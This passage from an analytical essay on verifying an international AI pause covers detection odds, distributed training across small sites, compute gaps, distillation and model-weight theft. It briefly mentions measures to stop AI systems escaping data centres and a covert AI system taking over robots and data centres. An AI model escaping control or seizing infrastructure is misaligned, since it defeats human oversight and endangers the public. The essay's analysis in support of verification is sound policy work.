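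Enforcers can respond by raising L. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, cyberattacks, military strikes, and the threat that other members will stop complying. Most of these would hurt the countries that used them, so a violator may doubt that those countries would follow through. Stopping the programme is a more dependable deterrent because it removes the benefit, however large. Enforcers can do this only if they know where the chips are and are willing to seize, disable or destroy them.

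A harder problem is that a large programme could finish training before it is likely to be found. By the arithmetic used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest proposed ceiling, in under eight months. In the invented example, the chance of finding such a programme is 17% in eight months, compared with 58% in three years. If the benefits stayed the same, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be the best size even with the severe penalty. Punishment after the fact may deter some governments, but it cannot undo the training, and copies of the finished system are much easier to hide than the chips used to train it.

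The eight months cover only the training. The developer must first gather chips, prepare a site and hire staff, and enforcers may notice any of these steps. A single training run may also not be enough. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, assumes that China hides 1.5% of its computing power and reports the group's estimate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. Over ten years, even a 5% yearly chance of detection gives a 40% chance of detection overall.

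The agreement can also make forbidden training slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest a goal of making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. A 20-day run would then take about five and a half years, and at a 25% yearly chance of detection, the probability of finding it before it finished would rise from under 2% to 79%. Nuclear safeguards use a similar idea. Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's task as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of material in time. For plutonium that could go straight into a weapon, the agency's standard is to detect the diversion of eight kilograms within a month. An AI agreement would need an equivalent quantity and deadline, and a strict ceiling would leave enforcers far less time than a loose one.

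Enforcers may also prefer not to know about a violation, because announcing one would force them to punish a powerful state, risk losing the agreement or admit that they will do nothing. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but stayed in the treaty until 2019. *Introducing Plan A* treats the collapse of the agreement as the biggest danger of moving too slowly, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that shares this fear might overlook a small hidden programme to save the agreement. The developer could then safely run a programme up to the size that other governments were prepared to ignore.

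Several arrangements would make it harder for governments to ignore evidence of a violation. If many countries search separately, no single government can suppress a finding. Small first steps, such as a request for clarification, let officials raise a concern without starting a crisis, and if governments agree on consequences in advance, they have less to decide under pressure. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse, and this would let each of them block it.

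A state that never joined the agreement only has to avoid or withstand what members might do to it. Inspectors have no right to enter, so P depends on evidence from satellites, spies and missing chips. L could range from near zero, for a nuclear power that members dare not attack, to the destruction of the site. Size still matters to a weaker state, because others can find and attack a large data centre. For a strong state, detection may not limit size at all, and members would have to rely on denying it chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative countries.

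### A line or a slope

Koopmanschap and Barten's findings imply a range of possible size limits for a covert programme, although they can be read as a single sharp limit. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of their paper, describes a "breakdown point" at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as forbidden training needs more than that, but adds that concealment may raise the figure. In the paper itself, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites up to ten times that size.

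Detection risk limits size gradually. The chance of detection rises with size, and rises fastest where a site starts to need cooling towers and its own substation, but there is no size at which a programme suddenly goes from safe to hopeless. Each developer may have a single best size, which depends on how much it wants the result and how seriously it takes enforcers' threats. Two governments watched by the same satellites could therefore reasonably choose programmes that differ tenfold in size. Enforcers cannot calculate a developer's best size because they don't know how much it wants the result or how seriously it takes their threats.

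Enforcers can use better sensors to make the risk of detection rise faster with size, and they can push developers towards smaller programmes by responding faster and more reliably. If they would act on what they detect, they can have some confidence that nobody will secretly gather a million H100-equivalents on one site. At 100,000, the outcome depends mainly on the penalty and the speed of the response. At 10,000, a careful state might well think the risk worth taking even if the penalty were severe. These figures assume that all the chips are on one site. The risk would rise more slowly with size for a developer who could divide them among many small sites.

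## Whether one programme can be spread over many small sites

Most of the evidence on power, heat and construction concerns single sites, but a limit on the size of a site limits the programme only if training has to happen in one place. This objection is serious, and how far it succeeds depends on how much data chips have to exchange while they train a model.

### Why developers train in one place

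A leading model is too large for one chip's memory, so developers split it across a group of chips. They usually run multiple groups, each with its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each group calculates how it would adjust the model's numbers, called parameters. The groups then average their adjustments and begin the next step from the same updated model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that no group can move on until the slowest has finished.

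An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for spreading a large training run over many small sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, each exchange of data between sites would take eight days. The run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

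Large companies can get round the problem with private cables. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia trained a model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch also describes a possible run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, which would add less than 1% to construction costs. The smallest of those sites would still draw 300 megawatts, so this approach does little to help a developer escape notice, though it helps companies that can't get enough power in one place.

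### Methods that exchange less

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results with the others. The sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Other researchers compress what the sites send, for example by transmitting only the largest adjustments and saving the rest for later.

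Contributors around the world used both ideas to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the sites exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, which together cut the traffic about 4,400-fold. The model scored 67% on a standard test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in conventional data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

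According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Covenant-72B was the largest published run to use DiLoCo-type methods as of May 2026. It took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the strictest proposed ceiling on training compute and roughly a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. But its sites were larger than the strictest proposal allows. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which equal about 18 H100s.

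The thousandfold gap is probably due more to money than to technique. Epoch AI finds that the largest internet-trained runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It judges that frontier-scale training over the internet is likely feasible, but doubts that these projects will catch up this decade, because they have to gather other people's spare chips. A government with its own chips would not have that problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep improving, frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

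Spreading a run over several sites wastes some computing, because copies of the model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. In experiments that Epoch cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 H100-equivalents spread over ten sites would do the work of about 6,400 at one site, and would still exceed the strictest ceiling within four days.

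### Reinforcement learning

The methods above are for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

Generating attempts is easy to spread over many sites. The machines generating them need a fresh copy of the model only from time to time, and send back only their attempts. They can also use a copy that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each other. In INTELLECT-2, a run that Prime Intellect spread over more than 800 machines or groups of machines, generating attempts took four times as much computing as training. About four fifths of the work could therefore happen at sites that need little communication.

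This weakens the case for a size limit most when a covert developer starts from an existing model and can therefore skip the stage that is hardest to spread. It also makes it harder to tell what a small site is doing, because a machine generating attempts does much the same work as one answering users' questions. A single site still has advantages, though, and Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

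### How many sites it would take

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts chips in different places as one group if they work together, so spreading a run over sites below its registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would be illegal. Rahman, who works at the same institute, simulated such a run to find out whether the rule could be enforced. The simulation assumes that no site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, that sites have 100-megabit internet connections, and that training can last up to 740 days.

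| Total computing | Sites | Cost of hardware | Computing that would give an equally good model in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| as much as GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| as much as Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

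The first three columns support the objection. Two small sites could exceed the strictest ceiling, and 34 could reach 10^25 FLOP. The last column is much less favourable to the developer, because a small site has only enough memory for a fairly small model, which the developer has to train on far more data than is efficient. A programme with 4,706 sites costs more than 100 times as much as one with 34, but yields only about three times as much useful computing.

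Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at today's frontier. That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which $3.8 billion of hardware does no more useful computation than GPT-4's training. Rahman argues that the last column undervalues models trained on moderately more data than is efficient, since developers often use extra data to make a model cheaper to run. But the model in the bottom row is trained on 51 times the efficient amount.

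Spreading a training run over many small sites also slows it down. The 625 sites in the table have about 10,000 H100-equivalents in total. By the arithmetic used earlier, the same hardware in one building would reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about three months, whereas the scattered sites have two years in the simulation. Searchers therefore have much more time to find the programme than they would if the run were fast.

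All these figures are large extrapolations. The experiments behind them used at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, while the simulation covers models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. It also assumes that the developer never runs out of good training data. Covenant-72B did better than several of the simulation's original assumptions, so the simulation may underestimate what the developer could do in some respects.

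### The proposed change to the reporting threshold

Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and a site that uses them can hold a larger model without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman therefore proposes that owners also be required to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The largest model that fits on one unregistered site would then shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A covert developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP would rise by about half.

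Those two effects presumably describe different goals. Five times 34 sites is 170, which would cost about $137 million at the paper's prices, far more than a 50% increase on $31 million. The smaller increase seems to be the cost of reaching the raw total with a worse model. An earlier summary, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), said the change would nearly double the cost.

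The new threshold would not help with the strictest ceiling. The two sites in the top row of the table each stay within 1,280 gigabytes already, as do the 4,706 in the bottom row. The threshold would make the most difference in the rows between, where developers would otherwise choose chips with more memory.

### More sites, more chances of discovery

Suppose that each of n sites has the same small chance q of discovery during the run, whatever happens at the others. The chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that searchers find at least one is

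1 − (1 − q)^n

With 100 sites and an independent 2% chance of detection at each, the chance that at least one is detected is 87%. The next table gives the result for other numbers of sites and for a 0.1% chance at each.

| Sites | If q = 2% | If q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 34 | 50% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 625 | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 4,706 | over 99.9% | 99% |

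The lower value of q may be more realistic for a very small site. Sixteen H100s draw only about 21 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes. But splitting lowers the developer's risk only if q is very low. If one site with 10,000 H100-equivalents had an even chance of discovery during its run, each of the 625 small sites replacing it would need less than about a 1 in 900 chance of discovery. The small sites would also have to stay hidden for about eight times as long as the single site.

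The formula probably overstates the risk to the developer, because the sites are not independent. They are likely to share suppliers, technicians and a cover story. A good cover story may protect all of them, though searchers may find many sites at once if it fails.

Ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents may worry enforcers more than hundreds of tiny ones, because they waste less computing, finish sooner and give searchers only ten sites to find. Unlike a tiny site, though, an unregistered site of that size is itself a violation under the draft agreement, so an inspector who got inside would not have to prove what the chips were doing.

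### When one site leads to the others

Rahman expects that finding even one site would produce evidence that can expose the whole operation. Inspectors might find records of other machines the site exchanged data with, trace who bought the chips, or question a technician who had worked at several sites. MIRI adds that people would have to visit every site for installation and repairs.

Inspectors who visit a site might also find no usable evidence, because sixteen chips are legal and the owner can say that they do ordinary work. Rahman concedes that a regulator might be unable to prove that such a site belongs to a larger network. In that case q should be the chance that someone both finds a site and recognises it as part of the network, which is lower than the chance of finding it. Closing one site also may not stop the run, because newer methods can continue when some sites drop out. Rahman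 therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

Inspections on that scale would go well beyond past practice. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year, too few to cover even the 34 sites needed for 10^25 FLOP.

### The signatures that remain

Splitting a programme into small enough sites makes power, heat and construction almost useless as clues, but it increases the number of chips the developer needs. Rahman estimates that a scattered run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as one in a single data centre. A good register of chips would therefore be more effective against a scattered programme than against a concentrated one. Present counts are too imprecise for this, since the 75,000 H100s at 4,706 sites would be less than a tenth of the chips that may be unaccounted for.

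A scattered run must also send data between sites. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that the volume of data and the addresses it goes to could reveal a split run, but only if cloud companies share what they see. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful about detection on rented chips, because fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and those companies could check customers' identities and pool their records. Neither approach would do much to detect runs on chips the developer owns. Rahman finds that a site in a 10^25 FLOP run could need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American household's download speed, and rates monitoring internet traffic as very ineffective.

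Staff numbers probably rise with the number of sites too. MIRI relies on this, along with chip tracking and inspections, when it judges that such a network is highly unlikely to stay secret. But that summary assumed tens of thousands of sites, while the later paper estimates that 34 would be needed for 10^25 FLOP and two for the strictest ceiling, which a handful of people could look after. Even 4,706 sites might not guarantee a leak. If each site added two people who knew the secret, the lower rate in the leak model would give about a 7% chance of exposure in two years.

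Rahman's own ratings are more cautious than MIRI's summary. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip register with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups. Against states, the rating for whistleblower programmes drops to low and the register's to medium, and no other measure is rated above medium. Rahman's case for catching a state therefore depends on using several of these measures together.

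## How far the size limit holds capability below the legal frontier

The fourth premise, that a small covert programme stays below the legal frontier, depends on how much training the hidden hardware can do and how much training went into the best lawful systems.

### From hidden chips to training runs

The earlier calculations assumed that an H100 reaches half its top speed, which is fair for a run of a few days or weeks. Over a whole year, faults, restarts and idle time take a further share, so 40% is safer. One chip then performs

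10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

a year. The table applies this rate to three sizes of covert programme and to Colossus 2 in Memphis.

| Hardware | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 FLOP (strictest ceiling) | Time to match DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) | Time to match Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (loosest ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | 12 days | 4 years | 8 years |
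| 100,000 H100e | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 28 hours | 5 months | 10 months |
| 500,000 H100e | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.4 hours | 6 hours | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100e) | 1.4 × 10^28 | 40 minutes | 2.5 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute was the largest it had published for any model by September 2025. Later models have probably used more compute, since a site like Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 training run in two weeks.

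These times are best cases for the developer. They assume that the first attempt succeeds and that every chip works on a single run from the first day, which would not happen in a programme spread over many sites.

### A frontier that moves and a frontier that stands still

If the rules let lawful training keep growing, a programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents has little chance of keeping up. It has less than 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2 alone. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would grow 625-fold in the four years the programme would need to match Grok 4.

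Under the strictest ceiling, the same programme would exceed the permitted training compute in about three days, and within a year it could train a model with 130 times that amount. Lawful developers could train nothing new on that scale, so only systems that existed before the agreement would be ahead of it. The limit on the programme's size would then delay it without capping what it could eventually do. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take four years with 10,000 H100-equivalents and five months with 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites anywhere in that range, so the time a covert programme would need to reach that level of capability is uncertain by several years.

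A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP falls in between. Lawful training runs would keep growing until they reached the ceiling, which might not take long, because Colossus 2 could reach it in four weeks. After that, lawful developers could advance only through better methods and data. A covert programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to reach the ceiling and would probably stay behind throughout. One with 100,000 would reach it in ten months.

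### How many years a shortage of chips is worth

A shortage of computing is easier to interpret as a delay. Suppose the leading developers' training runs grow g-fold a year, and a covert programme can manage only a run R times smaller than theirs. The programme is then using as much computing as the leaders did some years ago, and the number of years is

ln(R) / ln(g)

With a hundredfold shortage and fivefold yearly growth, the answer is 2.9 years.

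The 2.9-year lag overstates the gap in capability, because a covert developer could use newer methods than the leaders had 2.9 years ago. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, and the covert developer knows about them, the leaders' effective computing grows 15-fold a year. A hundredfold shortage of computing then puts the covert developer 1.7 years behind.

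| Shortage of computing | Years behind, counting computing alone | Years behind, if the covert developer has current methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 30 times | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 400 times | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 | 2.6 |

If the covert programme cannot add chips, it falls further behind. After another year of fivefold growth at the frontier, a hundredfold shortage becomes five-hundredfold, and the lag with current methods rises from 1.7 years to 2.3. If the legal frontier is frozen, the lag shrinks instead, because the covert programme can run its chips for longer and adopt better methods.

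### What the FLOP count leaves out

A final training run comes after a long series of experiments. Epoch has estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory work rather than to the final runs of the models it released. If a covert programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents used four fifths of a year's computing for such work, it would have about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP left for the finished model, slightly more than GPT-4 took. It could save much of the computing used for preparatory work by relying on published experiments, but it would have to run its own to go further than those had.

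Data and talent would also be harder to get. Text for the first stage of training is easy to copy, but developers increasingly pay specialists to write problems and grade answers, and they learn from how millions of customers use their products. A covert programme has no customers and could not openly hire thousands of specialists. For all these reasons, it is likely to be weaker than one would expect from its chips alone.

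The finished model also needs chips to run on. A model that uses 100 billion parameters to generate each token (a fragment of text) needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At a tenth of its top speed, a plausible rate for this kind of work, one H100 could generate 500 tokens a second, and 10,000 could generate 5 million. If each copy generated 50 tokens a second, the programme could run 100,000 copies at once. That would be a large workforce for AI research, but training would have to stop while the copies used all the chips. A lawful developer with a hundred times the hardware could run 10 million copies.

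### The AI Futures Project's covert programme

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a detailed model of a covert programme competing with a legal frontier. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its authors present the scenario as a recommendation and put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15% (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026).

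In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029, pause new training while they check each other's chips, and restart research under joint rules in 2030. The legal frontier then advances until 2035, when lawful AI matches top human experts in every field, and developers hold it at that level until 2040.

The search for hidden chips starts with declarations from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Hamamoto writes that within a year it covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Inspectors cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal data centres holding half of that 1%, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to whoever holds the rest. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar starting point in their summary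 of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. They say about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that owners could declare.

Accounts of the plan differ on how much China hides. *Introducing Plan A* gives 1.5%, while in the scenario itself each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The AI Futures Project estimates 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. The project's median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting any that searchers find later. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert programme has about 500,000.

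The covert programme would still be fifty times the size at which physical searches become unreliable, so the model depends on how much computing everyone else has, not on detection keeping the programme small. The AI Futures Project assumes that the world will own about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and that about half of them will be used for AI research and development. The world total would then be ten times Epoch's figure for the end of 2025, which requires growth of about 2.1-fold a year, slightly slower than chip sales have been growing. The covert programme would have 1/400 of the world's computing and 1/200 of the computing used for AI research and development.

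A reader of the branch inferred that the covert programme would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. In the version of the story where the United States races ahead without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the deal would have taken full effect. The reader asked why the covert programme should need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when the deal makes almost all AI research public. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the programme would have very little of it. It added that Plan A gets most of its progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, partly to limit how much a covert programme can learn from published work.

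These figures fit the simple rule that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. With 200 times less computing power, the covert programme takes about 14 years to do one year's work, and the square root of 200 is about 14. The project's actual model has more parts, so the rule is only a rough guide to how the answer changes with the size of the hidden stock.

| Hidden H100e | Shortage against lawful AI research in 2029 | Years to do one year's work |
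|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 times | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 times | 32 |
| 500,000 | 200 times | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 67 times | 8 |
| 3 million | 33 times | 6 |

A programme held to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents would pose little threat under this rule. But a programme at the project's median of 1.5 million would reach superintelligence around 2038, two years before lawful developers may move towards it in the scenario. A programme with 1.5% of the world's stock, shown in the last row, would get there around 2036. At these two larger sizes, Plan A's safety depends on somebody finding the covert programme or slowing it down.

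The rule relating research speed to computing is also uncertain. If speed were proportional to computing, the programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 200 years to do one year's work. If speed rose only with the cube root of computing, because good ideas matter more than the number of experiments, it would need about six years. Nobody has experience of research that AI systems do largely by themselves, the kind that matters most here.

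In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors put the overall chance that a covert programme would match top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then at around 50%. The author also estimated that the programme would have about 30 times less computing than the leading laboratories had before the deal. This shortage is smaller than the 200-fold figure because it compares the programme with individual laboratories.

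### Objections to the model

Readers asked whether a covert developer could avoid competing for computing power by finding a radically better design, such as one modelled on the brain. An author replied in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that sudden advances which work with far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and Plan A gives no reason to expect faster progress on them. This is a reasonable judgement about the average case, but it is weaker as reassurance, because a covert developer would need to succeed only once and a shortage of chips would push it towards this kind of research.

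A second group of objections concerns how long the hardware would last. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that AI chips mostly break after about five years, which would cripple a programme that could not buy replacements. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, fewer than a quarter would be left after fourteen years. A developer could make them last longer by running them less hard, but would get less computing from them.

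The date of the deal matters too. The project expresses much more concern about covert programmes if a deal begins after AI systems have largely taken over the writing of AI software. The hidden developer would then have little development left to do, and its AI systems could do much of it. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that point. If it began several years earlier, the programme would have further to go, and there would be fewer chips in the world to hide.

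Another reader worried that a pause would use up the American lead. Chinese developers would catch up with the permitted level while American ones waited, and if the deal then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be close to superintelligence. The authors replied that by 2040 lie detectors and new monitoring technology would make everyone very confident that no covert programmes existed. Neither technology is reliable enough yet. The authors also think searchers would very probably find a programme of that size without either technology, but they are less sure of this.

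A reader suggested destroying many of the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which would fix the legal frontier in place instead of letting lawful AI advance. One author called this a serious alternative but pointed to a weakness. Under Plan A, a covert programme with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage because lawful AI would be far ahead of it. Under a long shutdown, the same programme might improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold in ten years and come close to automating AI research, while lawful AI made no progress.

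The reader was less afraid of that outcome, arguing that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would probably be too frightened of AI to cheat. The reader also thought there was a better than 70% chance that spies would uncover any secret programme, after which somebody would bomb it. In a world without large data centres or robot factories, a cleverer system would have to build them, and others would notice, whereas under Plan A it could try to take over existing ones. Another commenter replied that each government would still gain power by secretly exceeding the agreed level, however dangerous both believed AI to be.

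Comparing capability alone leaves out the robots and data centres that a covert system could take over. A system slightly above a frozen frontier may have few ways to turn its advantage into power, while one that remains below a moving frontier may still be dangerous if it can seize control of a much larger lawful industry. Even so, a programme with 100,000 chips matters far more under a shutdown than under Plan A.

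### Developers who manage with fewer chips

Chinese AI companies have far fewer chips than American ones but remain close to them in capability. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged Chinese models to be about three to six months behind. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch has estimated that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023.

China's record is compatible with the claim that fewer chips mean much weaker systems, because the country is not short of chips by anything like a factor of 100. ChinaTalk and a separate, independent analysis both put its total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk is confident only that this is right to within an order of magnitude. According to a customs-based estimate published by Epoch, about seven times as much AI computing has gone to the United States as to China. If Chinese developers have current methods,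 a sevenfold shortage converts to a lag of just under nine months, which is close to the gap that Epoch observed. The Chinese record is therefore little guide to how a programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents, 1/280 of ChinaTalk's figure for the country, would perform.

Chinese companies' shortage of computing power is also smaller than their chip ownership suggests, because they rent computing power from data centres abroad, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves out. According to the same piece, smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to come close to the largest American cloud companies. A covert developer could not count on renting as much, because a large order would attract attention from a cloud company that checked its customers.

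DeepSeek fits the argument less well. It trained V3, the model from which it made R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about two months. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the cluster was roughly a fifth of the size at which physical searches become unreliable. R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Grok 4 followed six months after R1 and took about 125 times as much computing. Even with current methods, a shortage of that size corresponds to a lag of 1.8 years, so DeepSeek did considerably better than the amount of computing it used for training would predict.

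The comparison partly overstates that success. Grok 4 took an unusually large amount of computing for its time, and other leading models may have used much less. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 excludes its earlier research and experiments, and the company had more chips than the 2,048 in that cluster. Test scores can also overstate a follower's capability, because developers can prepare for the kinds of question the tests contain. Even so, a final run well within reach of a small covert programme produced a model close to the best in the world, at a time when the leaders had far more hardware.

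DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing what to try, because OpenAI had already shown that models solve harder problems if they learn to reason at length before answering. Recorded Future describes Chinese companies as proficient at adopting techniques from American peers and from one another. It also attributes part of their progress to sharing and building on open-source models and code.

### Copying frontier models

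A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. DeepSeek compared this with reinforcement learning, using two copies of the same medium-sized model. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 47% on a mathematics competition, while the copy trained on worked answers from R1, DeepSeek's own stronger model, scored 73%. This suggests that copying a skill is much easier than developing it, though the test does not show how much DeepSeek gained from American models.

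A covert programme may need very little hardware to make an existing model more capable. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained an open model to reason through hard mathematics problems using 1,000 examples with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, few enough to need no monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues. However, the open model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in a far larger training run.

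In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the models. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens (fragments of text), the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Copying can therefore contribute to the last stages of training, where developers teach a model specific skills, but it cannot replace the first stage. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Chinese companies' closeness to the frontier comes from copying, because the companies do not publish all their training data.

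A covert programme could use several of the same shortcuts. It could download models whose developers have released their weights (the numbers set during training), and no agreement could recall the copies already on private computers. It could also read published research for as long as governments allowed publication. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A's public research might help someone make an existing open model dangerously capable. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has accepted the related criticism that publishing research would not do enough to slow the development of new algorithms, and said that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

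Learning from lawful models that remain under their developers' control would be harder, though probably not impossible. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the author who estimated the covert programme's chances argued that it would struggle to use lawful expert-level AI for its research, because monitors would watch how customers used it. Anthropic's accusation partly supports this, since the company noticed the accounts, but only after millions of exchanges. A covert developer could also ask for less at a time and spread its questions over more accounts.

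Copying helps a follower get close to the leaders much more than it helps the follower pass them. If lawful AI keeps improving, a covert programme that copies well may stay only months behind, as the Chinese companies have, without ever taking the lead. Under a halt, lawful systems stop improving, so any progress the programme makes after catching up puts it ahead. A programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about seven hours to exceed 10^23 FLOP, the draft agreement's lower ceiling for further training of a finished model.

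### Theft

A thief who stole the weights of a leading model would avoid nearly all the computing that went into it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have enough fast memory to run it. The thief could therefore run a frontier model on hardware too small for even the strictest proposal to require monitoring.

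Preventing this would take security that few companies have needed before. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests facilities modelled on those where American defence agencies handle highly classified material, with thick concrete walls, armed guards, and computers cut off from outside networks. Staff would leave phones and memory sticks outside, and few would have access to more than one area of the work.

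*Introducing Plan A* describes similar precautions for lawful data centres, mainly to stop AI systems from escaping. Guards search people for storage devices, and network connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Such slow connections would make it hard to serve the public. If sending out a one-terabyte model is to take twenty years, the connection can carry only about 1,600 bytes a second, enough for roughly eight conversations at once. A busy site would need to send far more, so its operators would have to inspect outgoing data as well as limit its volume.

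Security that begins with an agreement also doesn't prevent earlier thefts. A state preparing to hide hundreds of thousands of chips would have strong reason to steal the best available models before the agreement, while only ordinary commercial security protected them. Foreign governments might not learn of the theft, because the owner would still have the original.

A stolen model would fall behind if lawful training continued, and the thief would have to steal again to keep up. But if lawful training stopped, a single theft would let the covert programme start level with the best lawful systems, and it would need computing only to improve on them. If that took a tenth of the computing used to train Grok 4, a programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do it in about five months.

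## How the limit weakens as less hardware is needed

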